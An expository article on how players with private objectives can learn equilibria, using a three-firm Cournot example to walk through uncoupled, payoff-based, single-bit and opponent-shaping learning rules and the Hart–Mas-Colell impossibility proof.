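# Learning an equilibrium when players cannot see each other's objectives: what must be shared, which structure can replace it, and how to check that structure

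## Games, equilibria and the information players lack

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's reward also depends on what the others do. A firm's profit depends on how much its competitors produce, and a driver's journey time depends on which roads other drivers take. The central idea of the field is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Textbooks usually assume that players know the whole game, so each could work out the equilibrium and play it from the start. Few real players know that much; a seller, for example, knows its own costs but has to guess its competitors'. Researchers who study learning in games therefore ask whether players who face the same decision repeatedly, adjust to what they see, and never learn the others' objectives will still settle at an equilibrium.

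### The basic terms

A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff function for each player. A profile is one choice for each player. A player's payoff function gives their reward for every profile, and this function is the player's objective. In rock-paper-scissors, "rock for Alice, paper for Bob" is a profile, and Alice's payoff function assigns it −1. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their choices. Roughgarden's *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2017) gives the usual example of a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, and so has equal chances of a win, a loss and a draw whatever the opponent does.

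A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Write xᵢ for player i's choice, x₋ᵢ for everybody else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff function. Then x is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative choice z.

In rock-paper-scissors the only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing one third each.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles such that a player told only its own part of the draw has no reason to depart from it. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they get 0 each. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A third party draws one of three profiles with equal probability (both swerve, only the first dares, only the second dares) and tells each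 driver only its own part. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will dare half the time, so swerving brings 4 on average and daring 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring brings 7 and swerving 6, and neither driver gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but this one is not a Nash equilibrium because the drivers' choices depend on a common draw.

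### Three firms and one price

Let three firms sell the same good and choose quantities x₁, x₂ and x₃. The price is 100 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and the firms' unit costs cᵢ are 10, 20 and 30. Each firm's payoff is its profit:

uᵢ(x) = xᵢ · (100 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − cᵢ).

Economists call this Cournot competition. If firm i makes slightly more, it earns the price less its unit cost on the extra output, but it also lowers the price of everything it already sells. The net effect per extra unit is price − cᵢ − xᵢ, which is zero at the firm's best quantity, so xᵢ = price − cᵢ. Adding the three equations gives a total output of 3 × price − 60. The price formula also gives a total output of 100 − price, so the price is 40 and the quantities are 30, 20 and 10.

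Solving the same condition for firm i, with its rivals' total output R held fixed, gives its best reply, which is to produce (100 − cᵢ − R)/2, or nothing if that number is negative.

| Firm | Unit cost | Best reply to rivals' total R | Equilibrium quantity | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 − R/2 | 30 | 900 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 − R/2 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 − R/2 | 10 | 100 |

Firm 1 can respond well without knowing its rivals' objectives, since their costs do not appear in the third column. It does need to know their total output, which it can work out from the price and its own output if it knows the price formula. But it cannot calculate the equilibrium without knowing their costs, because firm i's equilibrium quantity is, in general, 25 + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/4 − cᵢ. If firm 3's unit cost were 22 instead of 30, for example, firm 1's equilibrium quantity would be 28, and firm 1 could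 not tell this from its own records.

### Computing an equilibrium and learning one

Anyone who knows all three firms' costs can compute the equilibrium in a few lines of algebra. Other games are harder to solve. Roughgarden shows that a linear program quickly finds an equilibrium when two players have exactly opposed interests, and presents evidence that no fast method exists for two-player games in general, even when every payoff is known. The three-firm game is a good test case because it avoids this computational difficulty, so any trouble the firms have in reaching (30, 20, 10) comes from what they do not know and how they react.

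In learning, each player knows only its own payoff function, and the players repeat the game, each following some rule for choosing its next move. An uncoupled rule may use the player's own payoff function and everyone's past choices, but not the others' payoff functions. A payoff-based rule may use only the player's own past choices and the rewards they brought. No uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, a 2003 result cited in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025). Any success must therefore depend on some special property of the game.

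Playing best replies can overshoot even in a well-behaved game. Suppose the three firms start at zero output and then all play their best replies to the previous round at the same time. Their outputs jump to (45, 40, 35), which drives the price to −20. They then cut back to (7.5, 0, 0), and in the next round they flood the market again with (45, 36.25, 31.25). This happens because each firm responds to its rivals' previous outputs while those rivals are changing them.

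*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows that firms can reach an equilibrium with very little information. In its model, firms choose quantities, the price adjusts with a lag, and every firm has a private cost. Each firm sees only the price history and its own output, and does not know that it has competitors. It fits a model in which only its own output moves the price. The fitted coefficients absorb the effect of its rivals' output, so the firm computes a noisy best reply to what they have been doing. Chu and colleagues prove that play converges to the equilibrium of fully informed firms, provided that this equilibrium meets a stability condition. In simulations where the equilibrium was not globally stable, play could keep oscillating. Publishing the market's total output made convergence substantially faster. The proof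 relies heavily on the linear price rule, although the method also did well in a simulation with mild curvature.

Two measures recur in judging such rules. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. After T rounds it equals

the largest value over z of Σₜ uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ(t)), minus Σₜ uᵢ(x(t)).

Here z is a fixed choice and t counts the rounds. Suppose firm 1 alternates between 20 and 40 while its rivals hold their total at 30. It earns 800 every round, but would have earned 900 by always producing 30, so its regret grows by 100 a round and reaches 1,000 after ten. Its average output is still 30, the equilibrium quantity.

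Last-iterate convergence requires the choices being played, not just their average over time, to approach the equilibrium. For firm 1 that means quantities of 29, 29.9, 29.99 and so on. Play can cycle while its average converges, as *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) points out. Meeting the stricter standard takes longer. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports that, when two opposed players see only their own rewards, the error of the average can shrink in proportion to t^(−1/2) after t rounds, while the error of the current choices shrinks at best in proportion to t^(−1/3) in expectation.

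### Three kinds of structure

Most of the positive results rest on an assumption about how the players' payoffs fit together. There are three main ones, and one of them, monotonicity, is stated with the payoff gradient, the list of how fast each player's payoff rises as it changes its own choice:

v(x) = (∂u₁/∂x₁, …, ∂uₙ/∂xₙ).

Each entry of v is the derivative of a different function. For the three firms, vᵢ(x) = 100 − cᵢ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − xᵢ. At (20, 20, 20) this gives (10, 0, −10), so firm 1 gains by producing more, firm 2 gains nothing by changing its output, and firm 3 gains by producing less.

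An exact potential game has one function P whose change equals the mover's change in payoff whenever a single player moves:

uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = P(z, x₋ᵢ) − P(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

A potential function helps because players who improve their own payoffs one at a time all increase it, whether or not they know it. The three-firm game has one because its demand is linear. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, notes that quantity competition has a potential only if demand is linear.

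A monotone game satisfies, for all profiles x and y,

⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". The game is strongly monotone if the left side is at most −m‖x − y‖² for some m above 0. This helps because players who all follow their own payoff gradients in small steps do not push one another further from an equilibrium, and under the strong condition they close in on it, which is also unique by a theorem of J. B. Rosen. (Dong and colleagues write the condition for costs instead of payoffs, which flips the sign.) The three-firm game is strongly monotone, but small changes to a model can destroy the property: *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) gives a four-firm market that fails the test because its price cannot fall below zero.

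A two-player zero-sum game satisfies u₁(x) + u₂(x) = 0 for every profile x. A player who knows that the game is zero-sum therefore knows the opponent's payoff function, which is the negative of the player's own.

Each of these conditions depends on all the players' payoffs together. Suppose Alice knows her own rock-paper-scissors payoffs but not Bob's. If Bob's payoffs are the negative of hers, the game is zero-sum. If they are identical to hers, it is a potential game with her payoff function as P. Her own payoffs are the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from them which game she is playing. It is also unsafe to assume that these conditions hold by default. Bichler and colleagues observe that even the first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, fails the monotonicity condition.

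### Bidding software with private goals

Online advertising has this problem on a commercial scale. Advertisers increasingly hand their bidding to software called an autobidder (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026, *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*). The advertiser sets a goal, often a minimum value per dollar spent, and the autobidder pursues it across many auctions. Autobidders commonly bid the estimated value of each advertising slot multiplied by a single number, which they adjust as results come in. Each autobidder uses its own advertiser's valuations and reacts to prices that the other autobidders help to set.

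Anagnostides and colleagues prove that simple versions of this process can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the long-run outcome can't be predicted. This can happen with only two bidders and two items if the step size is large enough. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, prove that no efficient method can guarantee every bidder low regret while respecting all budgets or return targets, unless a family of problems theorists believe are hard turns out to be easy. In their simulations with three bidders, the multipliers cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

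These results show that such behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs in real advertising markets. The impossibility holds even if the platform sets all bidders' multipliers centrally, so pooling information would not solve the problem in general. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that budget-pacing bidders converge under a strong monotonicity condition, but they describe this condition as a joint one on all bidders that often fails.

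Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that online sellers don't know their competitors' costs and learn from the profit that each price brings. They also cite evidence that margins rose 28% in German two-station petrol markets once both stations had adopted pricing software, so play can settle away from the competitive equilibrium. Letting rivals share what they know can raise legal problems. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, would stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set prices. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has since approved a settlement of nearly $360 million for renters.

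Anyone who builds or judges such a system therefore needs to know what the players must observe or share for their play to settle at an equilibrium. Where the players cannot share that information or are not allowed to, one needs to know what they can assume about the game instead and how to check that assumption.

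## Listing what each player observes and what may be shared

The first step in building or judging such a system is to list what each player sees after every round, what it may send to the others, and what it was told before play began. This information limits the choice of learning rule, because a firm that sees only its own profit cannot use a rule that requires its rivals' quantities. The table runs from the least information to the most, except that a player in row 4 has less than one in row 3 because it sees only some of the others' choices. The last column shows the information firm 1 would receive in the three-firm game after each firm produced 20 units, which makes the price 40.

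| | What a player has | A rule that needs this much | What firm 1 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own reward, and at most one bit from each other player | Single-bit rule | Its profit of 600, and a yes or no from each rival |
| 2 | Its own reward for every available choice, or its own gradient | Gradient play | "+10", the extra profit per extra unit |
| 3 | Its own payoff function and everyone's past choices | Regret matching | Its profit formula and the quantities (20, 20, 20) |
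| 4 | The same, but it sees only its neighbours' choices | Gradient play with estimates passed between neighbours | Firm 2's quantity, and firm 2's estimate of firm 3's |
| 5 | The others' payoff functions or their derivatives | LOLA, which anticipates how rivals will learn | The profit formulas of firms 2 and 3 |

Some rules need no messages. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study a payoff-based rule in which each player keeps a benchmark choice, a benchmark reward and a private mood, content or discontent. A content player almost always repeats its benchmark choice and otherwise experiments with another. If its reward changes, it may become discontent and choose at random until it becomes content again, which is more likely after a high reward. As experiments become rarer, the players spend nearly all their time at profiles with the highest total reward, provided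 that every group of players can affect the reward of somebody outside it. Such a profile need not be an equilibrium. If each firm may produce 10, 20 or 30 units, one profile with the highest total profit is (30, 10, 10), where firm 2 could raise its own profit from 300 to 400 by producing 20.

Gradient play needs a richer signal. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) models players who each receive a list with one payoff for each of their choices and shift towards the choices that pay more, without using even their own payoff functions. For a player who mixes over a finite set of choices, this list is also its gradient, so the two share a row in the table. Suppose each firm changes its output by a tenth of the slope of its profit. From (20, 20, 20), where the slopes are (10, 0, −10), the firms move to (21, 20, 19), the slopes shrink to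 (9, 0, −9), and play approaches (30, 20, 10). Firm 1 can calculate its slope from the price, its own cost and its own output if it knows how far an extra unit lowers the price. Otherwise it has to estimate the slope from its profits.

Regret matching, a rule by Hart and Mas-Colell, uses the player's own payoff function and everyone's past choices. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) describes it. For each round in which it made its current choice, the player calculates how much more each alternative would have earned against the same choices by its opponents. It averages these gains over all rounds so far and switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to its average gain. Suppose firm 1 has always produced 20 units while its rivals produced 30 in total. It earned 800 a round and would have earned 900 by producing 30 units, so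 the average gain is 100. The rule divides this by a constant that must exceed 4,800 here, so firm 1 switches to 30 units in the next round with a probability of at most about 2%.

### One bit per player

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) shows how little the players need to send to find the equilibrium with the highest total reward. Its rule also covers games whose conditions change over time. With fixed conditions and outputs of 10, 20 or 30, the rule works as follows.

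1. Each firm draws a quantity at random and holds it for a block of rounds, except that it occasionally tries another.
2. From its own profits, it estimates what the drawn quantity earns and what its best quantity would earn against the same rivals.
3. If the drawn quantity falls short of the best by more than a tolerance, say 50, the firm sends 0.
4. Otherwise it sends 1 with probability ξ^(C − U), and 0 the rest of the time. Here U is its profit in hundreds, C is a cap at least as high as any profit it could make, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all the firms share.
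5. If all three firms send 1, each adds one to its private count for the quantity it was holding.
6. After many blocks, each firm commits to the quantity with the highest count.

Only four of the 27 profiles can pass the third step for every firm: (30, 20, 10), (30, 10, 20), (20, 30, 10) and (20, 20, 20). Their total profits are 1,400, 1,300, 1,300 and 1,200. Because the firms draw their bits independently, the chance of three 1s is the product of their probabilities. The exponents add, so this chance depends on total profit. Each extra hundred in total profit makes three 1s 1/ξ times as likely. The counts therefore shift toward (30, 20, 10), although no firm sees another's profit or quantity.

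The difficulty is choosing ξ. The proof holds only if ξ is below a limit that depends on the number of equilibria and on the gap in total reward between the best and the second best. In this example the limit is 1/4. If ξ is 0.2 and the caps are 12, 9 and 6, three 1s occur at the best profile about once in 1.2 billion tries. If ξ is 0.8, they occur 5.5% of the time, and the right quantities still lead in the long run. But the proof does not cover 0.8, and the firms could not know it was safe without knowing one another's profits.

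The rule saves messages but takes many rounds. In simulations with three players, three states and three actions, Kiremitci and colleagues ran a million blocks of 200 or 250 rounds each. That may suit software that plays constantly, but it is far too slow for firms that set output once a month. Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the shortfall in total reward, compared with the best equilibrium, grows as the sum of two terms. One is logarithmic in time, and the other is proportional to both time and the rate at which players try other choices within a block.

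The bit gives a player information that its own reward does not. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, tested an earlier version on a random ten-player game. The payoff-based rule with moods spent almost no time at the best profile in ten billion steps and fell about 11% short on average. The earlier version finds the highest total reward, and its variant for finding an equilibrium requires every player to see everyone's choices. The blocks in the 2026 version remove that requirement, since a firm can find its best reply by experimenting while the others keep their choices fixed.

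Players can also receive one-bit comparisons instead of rewards. In *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026), each player learns only which of two of its own choices is better against the others' current choices. Barakat proves that play converges to the set of Nash equilibria if a single function ranks each player's options the same way that player does. However, regret cannot be measured from these comparisons, because the same sequence of play can have zero regret in one game and steadily growing regret in another that gives identical comparisons.

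### Rules that use the opponent's payoffs

Opponent shaping is a family of learning rules that steer how the other players learn. The original one is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. An ordinary learner follows its own gradient as if the opponent were standing still. A LOLA player assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step too, and chooses its own move partly for its effect on that step. For two players, its update is

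x₁ ← x₁ + δ · ∂u₁/∂x₁ + δη · (∂u₁/∂x₂) · (∂²u₂/∂x₁∂x₂),

where δ is player 1's step size and η is the step size it assumes for player 2. The factor ∂u₁/∂x₂ measures how much player 2's choice matters to player 1. The last factor measures how player 1's choice changes the direction in which player 2 wants to move, and it is a derivative of player 2's payoff function. This is why the rule needs the opponent's payoffs or an estimate of them.

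With several opponents, the rule adds one such product for each. At the equilibrium (30, 20, 10), firm 1's own slope is zero. Each rival's output affects firm 1's profit at a rate of −30, and each unit that firm 1 adds lowers each rival's slope by 1. Both products are therefore +30, so firm 1 expands beyond 30 units, hoping its rivals will cut their output. If firm 3 instead wanted only to match firm 1's output, with payoff −(x₃ − x₁)², the product for firm 3 would be −60 and firm 1 would reduce its output. Firm 1 cannot choose between these corrections without knowing firm 3's objective.

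In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do best jointly by cooperating, but each gains in any single round by defecting. Foerster and colleagues found that 81% of LOLA players learned tit-for-tat in this game, compared with 21% of ordinary learners. These players knew both payoff functions and both strategies exactly. The paper also tests a version that infers the opponent's strategy from its behavior but still uses the opponent's rewards. In a game about collecting colored coins, players who knew each other's strategies took their own color about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for players who had to infer them. LOLA can also assume the wrong step size, as *COLA* (2022) points out, or wrongly assume that the opponent is an ordinary learner.

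Newer methods need less information during play. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule in advance against simulated opponents. In two-choice games, the rule uses only the player's own payoffs and strategy and the actions both players took. Information about opponents is built in during training instead, so the designer has to guess well what kinds of opponents the rule will meet. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the trained rule averaged a payoff of 3.96 per round and the learner averaged 0.90. Mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

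### What an inventory tends to miss

Lists of what players observe and may share often fail to distinguish the other players' actions, the objectives behind those actions, the number of players, and the constants that describe the whole game.

A player may observe only part of what the others did, and how much it observes can depend on its own choice. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) models feedback as a partition of the profiles into groups, where a player learns which group occurred but not which profile within it. For example, firm 1 can work out its rivals' total output from the price, but it cannot tell whether they produced (20, 10) or (15, 15). If firm 1 sees only its own profit and produces nothing, it learns nothing about its rivals, because its profit is zero whatever they do.

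Observing players' choices does not by itself reveal their objectives. Suppose firm 1 sees all three firms produce 20 and assumes that each is making its best reply. It would infer that firm 3's unit cost is 20, when the true cost is 30 and firm 3 is still adjusting its output. Even if every player makes an exact best reply, the choices may not identify the objectives. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) constructs two different games in which the players respond identically to every possible scheme of recommendations.

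Talebi notes that a payoff-based player need not know how many other players there are. But the rule that Shah and Marden study has a constant that must be at least the number of players, so whoever sets it needs an upper bound on that number. Setting other constants can require much more information. For example, the limit on ξ in the single-bit rule depends on every player's payoffs, though the constant in regret matching depends only on the player's own. When a rule comes with a guarantee, it is worth checking who could calculate each of its constants.

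Turn order is also information. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), one randomly chosen player may revise its choice at each step while the others keep theirs, which requires a clock or a coordinator. Turn order matters a good deal in the three-firm game, where simultaneous best replies overshot. If the firms start from zero output and take turns, their outputs are (45, 17.5, 3.75) after one pass, about (34.4, 20.9, 7.3) after two and about (30.9, 20.9, 9.1) after three.

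Shared randomness is just as easy to overlook. The two drivers' correlated equilibrium needed a common random draw, but the single-bit rule needs each player to draw independently. If three copies of the same software used the same random numbers, the chance of three 1s would equal the smallest of the three probabilities instead of their product, and the counts would no longer track total profit.

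### Reasons to share less

Privacy is the most obvious reason for players not to share information. Talebi presents payoff-based learning as protecting privacy because no player observes another's actions. Competitors also have legal reasons not to pool data, as the RealPage case showed.

How much players must share depends on the game. The three firms could find their equilibrium if each announced a single number, its unit cost. But Roughgarden presents a proof that, in general, two players who each know only their own payoffs may have to exchange a great many bits to find even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

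The main problem for the three firms is that one can gain by misreporting its cost. Suppose firm 3 reports a cost of 22 instead of 30, and all three produce the equilibrium quantities for the reported costs. Outputs become (28, 18, 16), the price falls to 38, and firm 3 earns 16 × 8 = 128 instead of 100. If it then cuts its output to 12 without telling the others, it earns 144. In both cases, its rivals earn less than if it had reported its true cost.

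Smaller messages don't remove this incentive. Kiremitci and colleagues show that a player can give its own reward more weight by using a smaller ξ than the others. If firms 1 and 2 use 0.2 and firm 3 secretly uses 0.008, the single-bit rule settles on (30, 10, 20), which doubles firm 3's profit to 200 and halves firm 2's to 200. Sharing nothing doesn't remove the incentive either. Shah and Marden prove that for any payoff-based rule that leads players to the highest total reward, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different payoff-based rule. A single player who always repeats one choice or chooses at random can also ruin the outcome for everyone. They suggest that protection against such players may require communication or coordination, which is an argument for sharing more.

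## Why no rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game when objectives are private

The three firms approached their equilibrium by gradient play although none of them knew its rivals' costs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule of the usual kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. This is true even though each player in the theorem knows its own payoff function completely, sees the others' exact probabilities at every moment, and lacks only their payoff functions. Real players have less information, since they see only the choices that those probabilities produce.

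### What the theorem says

Let x be the profile of mixed strategies, and let ẋᵢ be the rate at which player i is changing its strategy. A learning rule in continuous time is a formula for ẋᵢ. The formula could in principle use everybody's payoff functions, but an uncoupled rule has the form

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

So if player i has the same payoff function in two games, it must move in the same way from the same profile in both. The proof rests on this fact. The theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

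1. The rule is deterministic and has no memory, so the current profile and the player's own payoff function settle how it moves next.
2. Fᵢ is smooth, meaning that it has continuous derivatives with respect to x.
3. The rule works on a whole family of games, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium. In every game of the family, play stays at the equilibrium once it is there and approaches it from every starting point.
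4. Small displacements from the equilibrium die out exponentially. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ at the equilibrium. A small displacement w changes at the rate Jw, and its parts grow or shrink like e^(λt), where the λ are the eigenvalues of J. Every eigenvalue must therefore have a negative real part.

Hart and Mas-Colell give a game and prove that no uncoupled rule meets all four conditions on any family that contains this game and every game with nearly the same payoffs, however strictly "nearly" is defined. So even players who know one another's payoffs to within a tiny margin cannot be sure of reaching the exact equilibrium, although they could easily get close to it in such a narrow family.

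If the rule did not have to be uncoupled, the task would be trivial. The rule ẋ = x* − x, where x* is the equilibrium, moves straight towards x* and meets every other condition. But calculating x* requires knowing every player's payoff function.

### Three players who each want to mismatch the next

The game comes from James Jordan, who introduced it in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns aᵢ for showing heads against the next player's tails, 1 for showing tails against heads, and nothing for a match. The number aᵢ is close to 1 and appears only in player i's payoff function. If xᵢ is the probability that player i shows heads, its expected payoff is

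uᵢ(x) = aᵢ·xᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) + (1 − xᵢ)·xᵢ₊₁,

where the player after player 3 is player 1.

No equilibrium has a player who always shows the same side. Suppose player 2 always shows heads. Player 1's only best reply is tails, so player 3's only best reply is heads, and player 2 should then be showing tails. The same contradiction arises from any other starting point. Every player must therefore randomise, and a player randomises only if both sides pay it equally well. For player i this requires aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) = xᵢ₊₁. Solving for the three probabilities gives the only equilibrium:

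x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃), x₂ = a₁/(1 + a₁), x₃ = a₂/(1 + a₂).

Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on player 3's private number and not on player 1's own. Player 1 has to randomise in exactly the proportion that leaves player 3 indifferent, without knowing that proportion.

### The proof

The argument starts from the symmetric game, in which a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1 and the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose some uncoupled rule meets the four conditions.

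Now change only player 3's number, to a₃ = y/(1 − y) for some y close to 1/2. The equilibrium moves to (y, 1/2, 1/2). If a₃ is 1.1, for example, y is about 0.524, and if a₃ is 0.9, y is about 0.474. By the third condition, player 1 must stand still at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the changed game. But player 1 has the same payoff function as in the symmetric game, so it must also stand still there in the symmetric game:

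F₁(y, 1/2, 1/2; u₁) = 0 for every y close to 1/2.

F₁ is therefore zero along a whole line of profiles. Its derivative along that line is also zero, so ∂F₁/∂x₁ = 0 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The same argument applies to player 2, who cannot see a₁, and to player 3, who cannot see a₂, so all three diagonal entries of J are zero.

The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the real parts of the eigenvalues of J must add up to zero. They can't all be negative, which contradicts the fourth condition and proves the theorem.

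Hart and Mas-Colell also describe the instability. If a₂ changes as well as a₃, the equilibrium becomes (y, 1/2, z) but player 1's payoff function is still the same. Player 1 must then ignore small changes in x₃ too, and can react only to player 2. By the same reasoning, player 2 can react only to player 3, and player 3 only to player 1. J therefore has at most three nonzero entries, c = ∂F₁/∂x₂, d = ∂F₂/∂x₃ and e = ∂F₃/∂x₁, and its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of cde. The cube roots of a nonzero number lie 120 degrees apart around zero in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part and some displacements grow. If cde is zero, all the eigenvalues are zero and the fourth condition still fails.

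Gradient play is one such rule. In the symmetric game, player i's slope is 1 − 2xᵢ₊₁, so c, d and e are all −2 and their product is −8. The eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± √3·i, so play spirals away from the equilibrium. If play starts at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) and each player changes its probability by a tenth of its slope at every step, the profile after ten steps is about (0.51, 0.67, 0.33), and its distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.10 to 0.24.

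Pulling each player back towards 1/2, for instance with ẋᵢ = (slope of uᵢ) + 2(1/2 − xᵢ), puts −2 in each diagonal entry of J and makes the symmetric equilibrium stable. But if a₃ is 1.1, play settles near (0.512, 0.488, 0.512) instead of the equilibrium (0.524, 0.5, 0.5). For play to be stable, each player needs a position of its own to return to, and the right position depends on another player's payoffs. The error is small, since player 3 would gain only about 0.012 by always showing heads. The theorem rules out exact convergence but has much less bearing on whether a rule can get close to equilibrium.

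### What the proof does not use

The argument does not assume that players are rational, try to raise their payoffs, or follow any particular learning rule. For example, suppose each player reverses gradient play and moves towards the side with the lower payoff. Then c, d and e are all +2, their product is 8, and one eigenvalue is 2, so play still leaves the equilibrium.

Earlier impossibility results, starting with one by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, concerned rules under which players roughly improve their payoffs against the others' play. These include best-reply play and fictitious play, in which players reply to the average of past choices. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that all these rules are uncoupled, and they attribute the failures to players not using each other's payoffs instead of to the way players pursue their own. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation,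 Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, extend the argument to players whose strategies are quantum states.

The failure does not depend on players being indifferent at equilibrium, as they are in Jordan's game. Hart and Mas-Colell give a second example in which each player has a single best reply to anything the other does. Two players each choose a point in a disk, and each wants to be as close as possible to a target that depends on the other's point. Near the centre, the target is twice the other player's point. Farther out, the target is also rotated, which prevents a second equilibrium, so the only equilibrium has both players at the centre. If both players start at the same point z near the centre and move straight towards their targets, each heads for 2z, so both move outwards. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that every uncoupled rule that meets their conditions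 on nearby games has a growing displacement from equilibrium in this game too.

Neither problem arises in the three-firm game. When firm 3's cost rises from 30 to 34, firm 1's equilibrium output rises from 30 to 31, and its rivals' total output falls from 30 to 28. Firm 1 can see that fall, and its best reply to 28 is 31. In Jordan's game, a change in a₃ moves player 1's equilibrium probability but no one else's, so player 1 sees no change to respond to. The firms' best replies are also mild, since each firm cuts its output by only half a unit for every extra unit its rivals produce.

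Hart and Mas-Colell cite a result by Aumann and Brandenburger that, in essence, rational players who each know the profile and their own payoff function must be at a Nash equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses exactly that knowledge. The knowledge is enough for a player to check that it has no reason to move, but the theorem shows that it is not enough to guide all the players to an equilibrium in every game.

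### How structure carries information

The theorem needs a family that includes every game near the symmetric one. Hart and Mas-Colell remark in a footnote that knowing a game belongs to a special family can itself give a player information about the other players' payoffs. Every structural assumption in this subject relies on that idea.

Suppose the three mismatching players know that their private numbers are equal, although the common value can vary from game to game. Player 1 then knows a₃, because it equals a₁. The rule ẋᵢ = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ) − xᵢ uses only the player's own payoff function, and it reaches the equilibrium in every game of this family. The theorem does not apply, because the family no longer contains all the nearby games. If the private numbers are not equal, the same rule leads the players to the wrong point. With private numbers 1, 1 and 1.1, it leads them to (0.5, 0.5, 0.524),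 but the equilibrium is (0.524, 0.5, 0.5). Player 2 can then tell that it would gain by showing tails, and player 3 that it would gain by showing heads. Player 1 is indifferent there, so its own payoffs give it no reason to move to 0.524.

Hart and Mas-Colell give two-player zero-sum games and potential games as examples of classes where rules that use only a player's own payoffs can reach equilibrium. A player who knows that a game is zero-sum knows the opponent's whole payoff function, but knowing that a game has a potential often reveals less. In the three-firm game, firm 1 can infer that firm 2's slope falls by 1 for each unit firm 1 adds, because firm 1's slope falls by 1 for each unit firm 2 adds, but it cannot infer firm 2's unit cost.

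Jordan's game has neither of the two main structures. It has no potential, because player 2's choice changes player 1's incentives but player 1's choice doesn't change player 2's. It is also not monotone, because the inner product in the definition is +0.02 between the profiles (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and it is never positive in a monotone game.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

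Some games are hard for learning rules even when all payoffs are public. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-player game that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the stars mark equilibria.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 * | 0, −1 | −1, 1 * |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 * | −1, 0 * |
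| Bottom | 1, −1 * | 0, −1 * | −2, −2 |

We can go from (Top, Left) to (Top, Right), (Centre, Right), (Centre, Middle), (Bottom, Middle), (Bottom, Left) and back to (Top, Left), changing one player's action at each step. That player is indifferent between the two actions, and every mixture of them is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

Milionis and colleagues assume that the rule is continuous and deterministic and that every equilibrium is a rest point. They also require a continuous function V of the profile that measures progress towards equilibrium. V must fall whenever play is not at an equilibrium and be constant on each connected set of equilibria.

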